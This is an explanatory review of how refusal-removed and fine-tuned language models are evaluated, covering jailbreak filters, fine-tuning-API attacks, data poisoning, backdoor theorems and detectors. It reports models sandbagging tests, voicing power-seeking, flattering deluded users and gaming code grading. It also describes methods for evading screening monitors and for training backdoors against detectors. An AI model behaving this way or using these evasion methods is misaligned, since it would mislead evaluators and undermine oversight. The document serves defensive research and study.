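*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), the paper that gave these programs their scientific basis, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. Removing the refusals barely changed most capability scores, but it lowered the TruthfulQA score of all 13 models by between 1.0 and 5.9 points. KL on harmless prompts was between 0.014 and 0.092, so all 13 would count as excellently preserved by Young's standard.

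*TruthfulQA* (2021) consists of 817 questions in 38 categories that invite a popular misconception, and a model does badly if it repeats the misconception. The smallest of the 13 drops is only about eight questions, and the standard error of a score near 50% is 1.7 points, so a single drop of that size could be luck. It is less likely to be luck that all 13 models dropped. If each model were as likely to rise as to fall, the chance of this would be 1 in 8,192. The true chance is higher because several of the models belong to the same families and might share a quirk. The paper also cites a 2023 study that found a similar drop.

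The lower TruthfulQA scores have at least two possible explanations. The models may have lost some knowledge, although the other tests show little sign of it. Or the safeguard may have helped the original models score well. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, and a model trained to be careful with such subjects is more likely to challenge a question's premise. Without that caution, it may go along with the misconception even though it knows as much as before. The second explanation seems more likely, and it matters to people who want a refusal-removed model for harmless reasons, because the caution was protecting them too.

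### Side effects of helpful-only training

The developer of one removal program told Stokel-Walker that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study from the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programmes for safety researchers, is the most thorough test of that claim. It examined five existing models: helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, and a version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with its refusals edited out of the weights.

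The researchers first looked for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They used a standard set of eight open-ended questions that don't ask for anything harmful, along with tests of power-seeking and of misconduct by AI agents. The helpful-only Qwen3-32B often failed badly. It advised users to take dangerous or criminal actions, said it wanted to dominate the world, and sometimes invented instructions telling it to ignore human laws. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 failed much less often, usually by saying it would like fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The edited Qwen3.5 also showed some misalignment.

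The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused requests from StrongREJECT, the set of harmful prompts that TamperBench also uses, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 sometimes did. When Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B complied, they often disowned the answer if the user asked about it afterwards. The researchers take this to mean that the training had changed the models' replies without giving them a consistent character.

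Sycophancy was common. The helpful-only Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, and the edited Qwen3.5, all supported users who described delusions. A model that learns never to refuse requests may also learn never to contradict users. Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when their operator instructed them to refuse, though they could follow other instructions.

A refusal count can mislead, as it does for questions that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The original Qwen3.5, when allowed to reason first, refused 21% of these questions and answered another 72.5% with a slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. The edited version refused none, but 96.5% of its answers had the slant. Judged by refusals alone, the edit was a complete success, but users were slightly less likely to get an unslanted answer than before. By comparison, the helpful-only Claude models refused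 or gave slanted answers to at most 6.7% of the questions.

Because the researchers didn't know how most of these models had been trained, they also made their own, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The training rewarded compliance with harmful requests and included maths problems to preserve the models' capabilities. These models showed many of the same faults, and misalignment generally grew as training continued. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned models on the same amount of harmless data. The control models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no flagrant misalignment, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the faults.

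The researchers also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on different models' compliant answers to the same prompts, and the amount of misalignment depended on which model had written the answers. Two helpful-only models can therefore learn to comply with the same requests and still behave differently elsewhere.

Some changes appeared in ordinary conversations. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a break-up and then asked about something else, the standard models almost always offered sympathy before answering. Many helpful-only models answered only the question. Instructing these models to be compassionate restored some of the warmth.

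### Training that reduced the side effects

The researchers then tried giving the models a coherent character. They wrote a description of a helpful-only assistant, including when it should still follow an operator's instruction to refuse, and trained the models on questions and answers about it. For a second set of models, they added synthetic documents based on the description.

Both versions were less misaligned than the models trained only to comply, and more willing to refuse when the operator asked them to. They expressed less regret, the Qwen models gave fewer censored answers, and compliance with harmful requests stayed high. To check whether the misalignment was merely dormant, the researchers also put harmful requests before the questions about power. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on documents but stayed well below that of the other helpful-only models.

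Sycophancy was harder to remove. The models still often supported delusions, even though their training included material meant to prevent this. They also showed more misalignment when they had to answer without reasoning first.

The added documents also introduced a new problem, sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The test gave the models simple arithmetic along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with their assigned goal. The models trained on documents sandbagged significantly more than the standard models or the other helpful-only ones. They occasionally sandbagged even without an assigned goal, after inventing one such as being deployed.

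### What this means for capability tests

Most of these faults make a model look less capable than it is. Leftover refusals and sandbagging both lower its score directly. Of the five existing models, the helpful-only Opus 4.5 stood out because it sandbagged much more often than the standard Opus 4.5 when assigned a goal. This was partly because the standard model often recognised the situation as a test and dismissed it, while the helpful-only one reasoned that the goal came before accuracy. An evaluator who relies on the helpful-only model to be honest about its dangerous skills could be worse off than with the standard one.

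Sycophancy could have the same effect in an uplift trial, though the study did not test this. A novice with a flawed plan gets more help from a model that points out the flaw than from one that praises the plan. Multiple-choice tests would not detect this difference, because they don't give the model a novice's plan to correct.

These errors are all dangerous because they lower the score, and developers treat a low score as evidence that a model is safe to release. Anthropic reports the highest score across versions, which protects against some of them. If removing refusals has damaged a skill, the standard model's score is used instead, provided that the standard model does the task. When the standard model refuses, the helpful-only model's score is the only measure of the skill, and the refused tasks are usually the most dangerous ones.

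An evaluator can narrow that gap by giving the original and altered models harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones, such as planning laboratory work on a harmless microbe. The tasks have to be close to the dangerous ones because a general benchmark can miss changes in a specific skill. In Young's results, Yi's MMLU score barely reflected the change in its maths performance. Refusals need to be counted separately, by reading or classifying the replies rather than searching them for apologies. For an open-weight model, it also helps to test several altered versions, as TamperBench does, because a clumsy removal of refusals understates the capability a more careful attacker would get.

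A helpful-only version is a poor guide to how the released model tends to behave. The training that removes refusals can also make a model seek power or flatter its users, so a test for either tendency could pick up side effects that the released model doesn't have.

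## Perplexity as a test for suspicious text

People who make refusal-removed models have the weights, but someone who attacks a closed model can only send text, as a prompt or as training data for a fine-tuning service. The company that runs the model can therefore inspect the text first, for example by measuring its perplexity. Fidelity checks compare two models on the same text, whereas this test uses one model to score different texts. A high score means that a text is improbable under the model and may deserve a closer look.

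### Filters on prompts

In 2023, some attackers made jailbreaks with programs that searched for a string of tokens to get a model to comply. The search didn't require the string to be readable, and it was usually gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested two filters against such prompts. One blocks a prompt if its overall perplexity is above a threshold. The other applies a threshold to short stretches of the prompt, because averaging over the whole prompt can hide a short run of gibberish. If 190 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 50 and ten gibberish tokens have a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only 65.

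Both filters caught every prompt the search program produced, but filtering also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts. Plainly worded harmful requests from AdvBench all passed because the researchers had set the thresholds at the highest perplexity in that collection. A perplexity filter detects odd text, whether or not it is harmful, so blocking plainly worded harmful requests depends on the model refusing them.

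Attackers soon made low perplexity one of their goals when searching for attack text. In *AutoDAN* (2023), attack text constrained to read naturally had a perplexity of 12, while the median for ordinary users' prompts was 126. A filter would have had to flag over 90% of ordinary prompts to bring that attack's success rate below 60%.

Later tests had similar results. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that perplexity thresholds work extremely well against unreadable attack text but poorly against readable text, and that a single threshold may not suit every topic. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) notes that harmless prompts can also score high if they contain technical documents, multilingual text or specialist jargon. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter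 flagged none of 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. The paper attributes this failure to how people deploy the filter rather than to its design, because the filter still catches the gibberish it was built to detect.

### Data sent to fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning providers can screen the examples a customer uploads and reject the dataset if too many break their rules. Some attackers evaded this screening by encoding the harmful examples. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025), OpenAI's moderation tool caught at most 0.2% of encoded harmful prompts.

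Encoded text is also conspicuous because the original model would hardly ever write it. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) built one monitor for rule-breaking and another for anything suspicious. Together they blocked 66% to 77% of the exchanges in two earlier encoding attacks on GPT-4o. In *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations did better, though nobody had tested it against an adaptive attack. Its accuracy was at least 96.8% on every encoding, including kinds absent from its training data, and at least 99.6% on harmless fine-tuned models.

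Several of these experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which is closing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, active customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027, but models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model.

### The limits of checking one sample at a time

Davies and colleagues argue that looking for unlikely text can't solve the problem. They call an exchange benign if the user and the model both keep to the provider's rules. They call it unsuspicious if the reply was likely enough under the model before fine-tuning, which amounts to a perplexity threshold on the reply. An attacker can then build a harmful dataset entirely from samples that pass both tests, provided that two conditions hold:

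- The provider allows some harmless requests that contain harmful text, as content moderators need.
- The model's ordinary replies vary in ways that recur across many prompts.

A check that sees one sample at a time can flag such samples only if it also flags ordinary ones. Total variation (TV), the measure of difference behind the safety bound for fine-tuning, limits how well any such check can do:

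detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(attack samples, ordinary samples),

where both rates are per sample. If the total variation is 0.02, a check that flags 1% of ordinary samples can flag at most 3% of the attacker's.

The same weak check can work on a whole dataset. Among 1,000 samples, it would flag about 10 in an ordinary dataset and up to 30 in the attacker's, and chance alone would rarely push the ordinary count above 17. Counting flagged samples fails only if the two distributions are the same or nearly so, and even then a provider could study how the samples relate to one another. The argument also doesn't cover tests of the finished model. Davies and colleagues say they designed their attack only to evade checks that judge each sample separately. They give some early evidence that attackers can make checks on groups of samples harder, but no general proof.

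Even for single samples, the argument depends on what the provider is willing to forbid. The definition of "unsuspicious" covers only the reply, so an unusual prompt can still meet it. If customers rarely send requests containing harmful text, a provider could ban them and accept losing some legitimate business. Davies and colleagues tested a ban that covered only the training data. With both monitors running, the attacked GPT-4o still answered 69% to 97% of harmful multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 82% to 100% without the ban. However, in one of the two versions they tried, the training samples no longer met the researchers' own standard of likelihood.

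The scores show that harmful information can get past the monitors, but they don't measure how much practical help an attacker would gain. Multiple-choice questions are a narrow test, and the attackers had similar questions with known answers to train on.

### Auditing the whole job

Benchmark retention cannot replace a proper check of the finished model. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Safety Threat* that GPT-4.1 scored about the same after malicious fine-tuning as after harmless fine-tuning on four of five benchmarks. On the fifth, a difficult science test, both versions fell from the original's 66.3, to 48.7 and 55.2.

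Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, use an AI agent for the whole detection task. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, can read the training data, query the original and fine-tuned models side by side, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts. It can also adapt those prompts to the style of the training data, which matters because many attacked models look fairly safe on standard prompts. With all its tools enabled, the agent can also run code and get a summary of the entire dataset. Finally, it gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

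The researchers tested the agent on eight attacks from earlier work and five harmless jobs, auditing each 20 times. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets.

| What the agent could use | Attacks detected with no false alarms | At 1% false alarms | At 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
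| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Training data and questions, ten audits and a final review | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The training data was the most useful single source, largely because it contained clues about how to question the model. Without it, questioning the two models detected almost nothing.

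The false-alarm rates are uncertain because they come from only 100 audits, 20 for each of five harmless jobs, so a rate of 1% is one audit. With all tools, a rule strict enough to avoid that one false alarm cuts detection from 56.2% of attacks to 6.2%. The grouped version detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms. In this version, ten agents audit the job separately, then another reads their findings, investigates further and gives the final score. But zero false alarms in 100 audits is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and five jobs can't represent all of a provider's customers.

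Even an actual false-positive rate of 1% would create a lot of work for human reviewers. If one job in a thousand is malicious, then out of 100,000 jobs, the agent with all tools would flag about 56 malicious ones and 999 harmless ones. About one in 19 flagged jobs would be a real attack.

Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. For example, training on a language with little available data had left one model occasionally willing to answer harmful requests. A provider would probably want to know about this accidental damage, but the study counts flagging it as an error. Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong auditor can jailbreak a harmless model and then blame the fine-tuning.

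A basic audit took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120. Ten audits and a review would probably cost only about a tenth of the job, so cost isn't the main obstacle. A newer model might be a better auditor than Claude Sonnet 4, which came out in 2025.

Adaptive attacks are a more serious concern. The researchers tried and failed to distract the agent, but they think a sophisticated attacker might succeed. None of their eight attacks was the kind that Davies and colleagues describe.

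### Monitors that read the training data

Reading the training data takes less effort than auditing the model, and it can stop an attack before training begins. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme actions that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. They mixed harmful conversations into ordinary chats, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random samples from each mixture for concern on a scale of 1 to 5.

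| Harmful share of the data | Samples rated 5 | Of these, harmful | Of these, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The harmful share of the top-rated samples falls from 71% to 33%, but the monitor itself may not have got worse, since there were fewer harmful chats to find. In each mixture, it gave the top rating to about 2% of the ordinary chats and between a third and a half of the harmful ones. These rates are rough because the counts are tiny.

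Lamerton and Roger suggest that a single flagged sample is enough to trigger an investigation. But at a false-alarm rate of 2%, 87% of ordinary sets of 100 chats would contain at least one flagged chat. A provider would do better to check more of the data and compare the number of flags with the usual number. If these rates held, 10,000 samples from the most diluted mixture would produce about 300 flags instead of 200, while chance alone would typically shift the count by only about 14. The provider would need to know the usual number for the customer's kind of data, which could be much higher for, say, a company that trains content moderators.

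Adding up flags works only if harmful samples get more flags than clean ones, and in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) they did not. The researchers trained models to favour a country, a religion or a politician, using data that seemed to teach only short answers. Word-frequency checks and AI judges flagged at most 5.8% of the planted samples, about the same rate as for clean data. Even when the judge knew the target and exactly how the attack worked, GPT-4.1 trained on the samples that judge kept still named the target as its favourite in 22% to 66% of answers. Rewriting every answer with another model weakened the effect in most cases but did not remove it.

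The same study's results are more hopeful for defenders against the attacks of Davies and colleagues. Draganov and colleagues recreated this type of attack data from harmless questions and mixed 1,035 such samples with 1,035 ordinary ones. A GPT-5 judge given a full description of the scheme removed every planted sample and kept every ordinary one. A real provider would not have that description, so the test shows only that a judge can recognise the samples when given one.

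All of these defences try to remove bad samples, which is harder than deciding whether to reject a dataset. Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on poisoned samples to sort data into five classes, one clean and four poisoned with different targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When used as a filter, it stopped the attack for only one of the four targets. But over thousands of samples, that small advantage could add up to strong evidence that the dataset was poisoned. The researchers did not test this, and a provider would need examples of the attack to train the classifier.

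### Questioning the finished model

When the data looks clean, the provider can still examine the model. Draganov and colleagues asked their models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, and had GPT-5 judge whether something was off. It flagged every evaluation of the standard attack, but also 30% of evaluations of a model trained without poisoned data. Direct questioning did much worse when the planted preference appeared only after a hidden trigger.

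Lamerton and Roger's models were harder to catch. They showed the trained behaviour in about 70% of test conversations that met the conditions for it. Yet five methods of questioning them detected nothing unless the auditor already knew which politician to ask about, and even then none succeeded in more than 17% of attempts. Comparing internal activations may work better. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) separated clean models from poisoned ones, even when as little as 1% of the poisoned models' training data was harmful, though mostly in tests on a model with only 0.5 billion weights.

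Lamerton and Roger's three main models would have passed a KL check on ordinary chats. The training that made them harmful also penalized KL divergence from the original model on such chats, as developers usually do. The finished models diverged from their originals by 0.002 to 0.004 nats per token, no more than the compressed Llama-3.1-8B that met Helcig and colleagues' strictest fidelity standard.

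## Hidden triggers and detectors that compare two models

A model has a backdoor if it behaves normally except on rare inputs, called hidden triggers, that an attacker has chosen. The trigger can be a fixed string, a topic, a writing style or a combination of conditions. It can make the model do anything from repeat a harmless catchphrase to stop refusing any request. Lamerton and Roger's models, which misbehave only with users who already hold extreme views, are a mild case.

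Hidden triggers are the extreme case for fidelity metrics because the reference set almost never contains the trigger. If the trigger is a string of twelve random letters, there are about 95 quadrillion possibilities, so nobody will include the right one by chance. Reviewers can add harmful requests to the reference set to check for changes in refusals, but they don't know what to add to check for a hidden trigger. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, recorded a mean KL of 0.000015 on eight prompts for an altered model, and warns that passing such a test shows little change on those prompts but does not ensure that complete answers are unchanged or that task performance is preserved.

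Comparing two models is much easier once the trigger is known. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) runs a clean model and a backdoored one on the same triggered prompts, and systematic differences in their activations point to the altered weights. This helps researchers study a backdoor only after they have found it.

### The undetectability theorem

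*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no efficient test can detect certain backdoors. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making a small change to it.

A backdoor is undetectable in their sense if every efficient algorithm A gives nearly the same verdicts on backdoored and honestly trained models:

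| Pr[A flags a backdoored model] − Pr[A flags an honest model] | is negligible.

"Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proofs treat black-box and white-box access separately. A black-box tester can only give the model inputs and read its outputs, while a white-box tester also has the weights.

The black-box theorem applies to classifiers from any training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, which is a basic assumption of modern cryptography. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce:

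backdoored model(x) = the attacker's chosen answer, if x contains a valid signature; the original model's answer, otherwise.

A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which the two models differ. Any fidelity metric that compares outputs will therefore show a perfect match on every reference set the tester could feasibly assemble, however many prompts it contains and however cleverly they are chosen. Reading the weights doesn't help the tester find a differing input either, but it may reveal the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide.

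Their white-box theorem is stronger but much narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features, and they give a similar construction for one-layer networks that use ReLU, a common activation function. The dishonest company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then detect the backdoor, even with the weights and training data. The cosine version assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the ReLU version assumes that a different problem is hard.

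These white-box backdoors have weaknesses. Anyone who sees a single altered input beside its original can copy the change to other inputs. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently outperform the key holder.

### What the theorem leaves open for language models

Neither result settles the matter for an open-weight language model. Reviewers have the model's weights, so the black-box theorem doesn't cover their case. The white-box theorem needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that a pre-trained model's weights don't follow one. A proof for a single layer also doesn't show how a hidden signal would pass through many layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box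 backdoors could survive further training by gradient descent.

Later proofs cover larger networks, but only under demanding conditions. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) proves white-box undetectability for deep networks and extends its method to language models. It assumes that developers scramble every finished model, including the honest ones, with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. In their own construction, the weights of honest and backdoored models are so close statistically that even unlimited computing power couldn't reliably tell them apart. However, the network's first layer must be a fixed random matrix, whereas language models normally learn theirs. The backdoor also does less, since it only lets its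 owner find different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same.

These theorems also concern whether a tester can distinguish a backdoored model from one an honest trainer might have produced. Someone reviewing a fine-tuned language model often has the public model it came from, and could compare the two sets of weights to look for an added signature check. But honest fine-tuning changes the weights too, so the reviewer must still work out which changes matter.

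Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if an attacker installs a trigger only through the labels of poisoned training data, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the trigger rule too. This is because training that installs the rule is itself a way to learn it from labelled examples. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn.

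Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of sixteen numbers. In one test, the rule depended on a single number in a secret position. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. When the rule combined all sixteen numbers using secret multipliers, both sides did no better than guessing.

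However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which the weights alone don't supply. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly. A reviewer with a suspicious model and no examples must still first find out which prompts to examine.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to narrow that search without knowing the trigger or the behaviour. The method takes a clean public model, called the anchor, that is usually a close relative of the suspect. The anchor is trained to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on ordinary prompts, and the two models are then compared to find other prompts on which they still differ.

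The loss is

L(θ) = average over ordinary prompts x of Σₗ ‖ rₗ(x; θ) − sₗ(x) ‖²,

where sₗ(x) is the suspect's activation vector at layer l, rₗ(x; θ) is that of the imitating model, called the reference, and θ is the reference's weights. The suspect's weights stay fixed. Activations grow larger in deeper layers, so the researchers also divide each layer's term by the squared size of the suspect's activations there. They used 3,000 to 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

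Comparing the suspect with the untrained anchor would reveal every effect of fine-tuning, most of them harmless. Training the reference to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts removes the differences that can be learned from those prompts. Because the prompts don't include the trigger, the reference should learn nothing about the hidden behaviour.

Each new prompt then gets two scores:

distance score(x) = Σₗ ‖ rₗ(x) − sₗ(x) ‖

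cosine score(x) = Σₗ ( 1 − cos( rₗ(x), sₗ(x) ) ).

The cosine score compares the directions of the vectors and ignores their lengths. Both scores use activations at the last token of the prompt, so the suspect model doesn't have to generate a reply.

A reviewer is unlikely to test the exact trigger, so the method depends on related prompts scoring highly too. They plausibly would, because a model that reacts to obsession with Harry Potter but not to a passing mention has to tell the two apart whenever Harry Potter comes up, and the reference model hasn't learned to do that.

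### Rankings for twelve suspects

Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts written by Claude Opus 4.7. Most groups covered ordinary requests, but a few were deliberately close to a trigger. For each suspect, the researchers ranked the groups by average score and had Claude rate how relevant each group was to the suspect's hidden behaviour.

The table reports nDCG, which adds up the relevance of the groups, with less weight for those further down the ranking, and divides by the best possible total, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers made the first four backdoors themselves, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the other eight suspects were public models.

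| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Random ranking | Distance score | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Sexist replies | Answers openly racist prompts with sexism | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Romantic exploitation | Turns romantic when a user is in distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Policy slant | Favours redistribution when federal staff ask about policy | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
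| Sleeper agent | Repeats a hostile phrase after a deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| BEEAR-5 | Drops refusals between two lines of Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| SPY Lab 3 | Drops refusals after a secret suffix | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| SPY Lab 5 | Drops refusals after a secret suffix | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek | Possible censorship of Chinese politics | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
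| Gemma-2 | Fails multiple-choice questions without a password | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| OLMo 3 | Games the automatic grading of its code | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the Harry Potter model, general prompts about Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group on the cosine score, and prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored about 3 standard deviations above it. Neither group met the condition for the hidden behaviour, but together they hint at what that condition is. The policy backdoor requires both a federal job and a policy question, and groups related to each half scored about 3 standard deviations above average.

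On the actual triggers, all eight backdoored models had cosine scores at least about 7 standard deviations above those for ordinary prompts. To check whether some groups score highly for every model, the researchers also graded each suspect's ranking against the other suspects' relevance ratings. The rankings always beat chance when graded against the suspect's own ratings, but rarely did against another suspect's.

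The distance score can also rank text that the suspect model generates. The Harry Potter model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. The score ranked that text second.

### Weak results and missing controls

The clearest failure was DeepSeek, where the ranking was barely better than chance and no relevant group reached the top ten. Qwen2.5 did better, but the comparison can't establish that anyone installed the censorship deliberately. OLMo's perfect score is less impressive because only one group was relevant. The model had also been trained almost entirely on graded coding tasks, so a large difference on prompts about grading might only reflect that training.

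The SPY Lab results need similar care. The triggers were arbitrary strings that didn't appear in the ranking. The high-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harm, which suggested that somebody had tampered with the model's refusals. But the anchor was a separately trained chat model from the same base, and two such models would handle some harmful requests differently even without a backdoor.

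A more distant anchor works much worse. With Llama-3.1-8B as the anchor for two of the Qwen backdoors, nDCG fell from 0.73–0.78 to 0.39–0.48, compared with 0.28 for a random ranking. For the romantic backdoor, the cosine score put no relevant group in the top ten.

The most important missing test is on honestly fine-tuned models. A ranking always has a top result, even when the suspect model is harmless. The researchers reported no rankings for honestly fine-tuned models apart from one Llama-2 control for the censorship result, so nobody knows how often the method would mislead an auditor. They present it as an aid to human auditors and caution that a clean result doesn't prove a model is safe.

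It is also unclear whether this detector beats other methods. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two earlier ones. One looks for the strongest directions in the weight changes, and is evaluated by how many triggered inputs it catches at a fixed false-alarm rate. The other averages activation differences over the first few tokens of generic text, and is evaluated by how well an AI agent describes what the fine-tuning was for. The two sets of results can't be compared because they measure different things.

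### An attacker who trains against the score

Haselhorst and colleagues then gave the attacker knowledge of the method, though not of the defender's prompts. The attacker trains the Harry Potter backdoor while keeping the suspect's activations close to the anchor's:

minimise (backdoor loss) + λ · average over S of Σₗ ‖ sₗ(x) − aₗ(x) ‖²,

where aₗ(x) is the anchor's activation vector and λ sets how heavily the attacker penalises differences. The set S contains either near-misses alone, meaning prompts close to the trigger that shouldn't set it off, or near-misses and ordinary instructions. The last two columns of the table describe the group of general Harry Potter prompts.

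| Prompts in S | λ | Backdoor works when it should | Fires when it shouldn't | Standard deviations above average | Rank out of 518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 100% | 0% | 3.24 | 1 |
| Near-misses | 10 | 43% | 6% | 3.12 | 9 |
| Near-misses | 25 | 44% | 13% | 2.94 | 14 |
| Near-misses | 50 | 35% | 8% | 2.40 | 16 |
| Near-misses and ordinary | 10 | 48% | 8% | 1.64 | 31 |
| Near-misses and ordinary | 25 | 31% | 4% | 2.06 | 22 |
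| Near-misses and ordinary | 50 | 13% | 2% | 0.91 | 86 |

Every version of the attack made the backdoor much less reliable, which is evidence that hiding a backdoor weakens it. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour, but that depends on how much reliability the attacker needs. In the table's fifth row, the backdoor still works 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group has dropped to 31st. An auditor who reads the top ten groups, or even the top 5%, would miss that group. If repeated attempts succeeded independently, three attempts would set off the backdoor at least once 86% of the time. The auditor might still notice the misfires or another related group, though the table doesn't give the ranks of other related groups.

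This was a fairly weak attacker. The researchers tried one backdoor, three penalty strengths and two sets of prompts. The penalty pulled the suspect towards the original anchor, whereas the defender compares the suspect with a reference trained to imitate it. A stronger test would let the attacker run the whole detection procedure on similar prompts and train against the result. It would also check whether longer training restores the backdoor's reliability. The 3.24 in the first row matches the distance score reported elsewhere for this group, not the cosine score of about 6, so the attack's effect on the cosine score, which is more sensitive, is unknown. Haselhorst and colleagues call this part of their analysis preliminary.

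*Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) showed that other detectors that read a model's internals have failed against attackers who trained against them. A purpose-built test set restored detection.

### Why this score is harder to satisfy than a KL limit

An attacker who knows the reference set for a KL check can train the model to pass it without weakening the backdoor, because the set doesn't contain the trigger. With activation matching, the attacker can't compute the final score in advance, because it depends on a reference that doesn't exist until the defender has chosen a secret corpus and trained on it. The attacker has to make the hidden behaviour hard to find for a whole range of possible references. The defender can also keep the evaluation prompts secret, so the attacker doesn't know which neighbours of the trigger to disguise. This secrecy gives limited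 protection, since ordinary prompts are easy to obtain and the method is supposed to work with any reasonable collection of them, so an attacker could practise on a similar one.

The damage to the backdoor is the more valuable protection because it doesn't depend on a secret. A selective backdoor has to distinguish its trigger from similar prompts, and the score is designed to detect signs of that distinction. Removing those signs tends to make the backdoor worse at distinguishing them, which would explain why the penalised backdoors fired less often on the trigger and sometimes fired on the wrong prompts.

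That drawback largely disappears if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because it has no related topics for an auditor to find by chance. The SPY Lab triggers scored 65 and 95 standard deviations above ordinary prompts on the cosine score, but only when the researchers supplied the exact suffix. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that they don't expect their method to find such triggers from ordinary prompts. An attacker who chooses one can evade the search for neighbours without making the backdoor less reliable. The auditor's best hope is then that the attack has left other traces, such as the changed handling of harmful requests in the SPY Lab models.

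## Designing an evaluation when the attacker knows the metric

Haselhorst and colleagues let their attacker know the detection method but not the defender's prompts. This follows a rule that Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed in 1883 and cryptographers have used since, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works and to keep secret only a key that is easy to replace. Applied to a fidelity metric, the rule means assuming that the attacker knows the formula and the pass mark, and keeping only the prompts secret and easy to replace.

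### What adaptive attacks did to published defences

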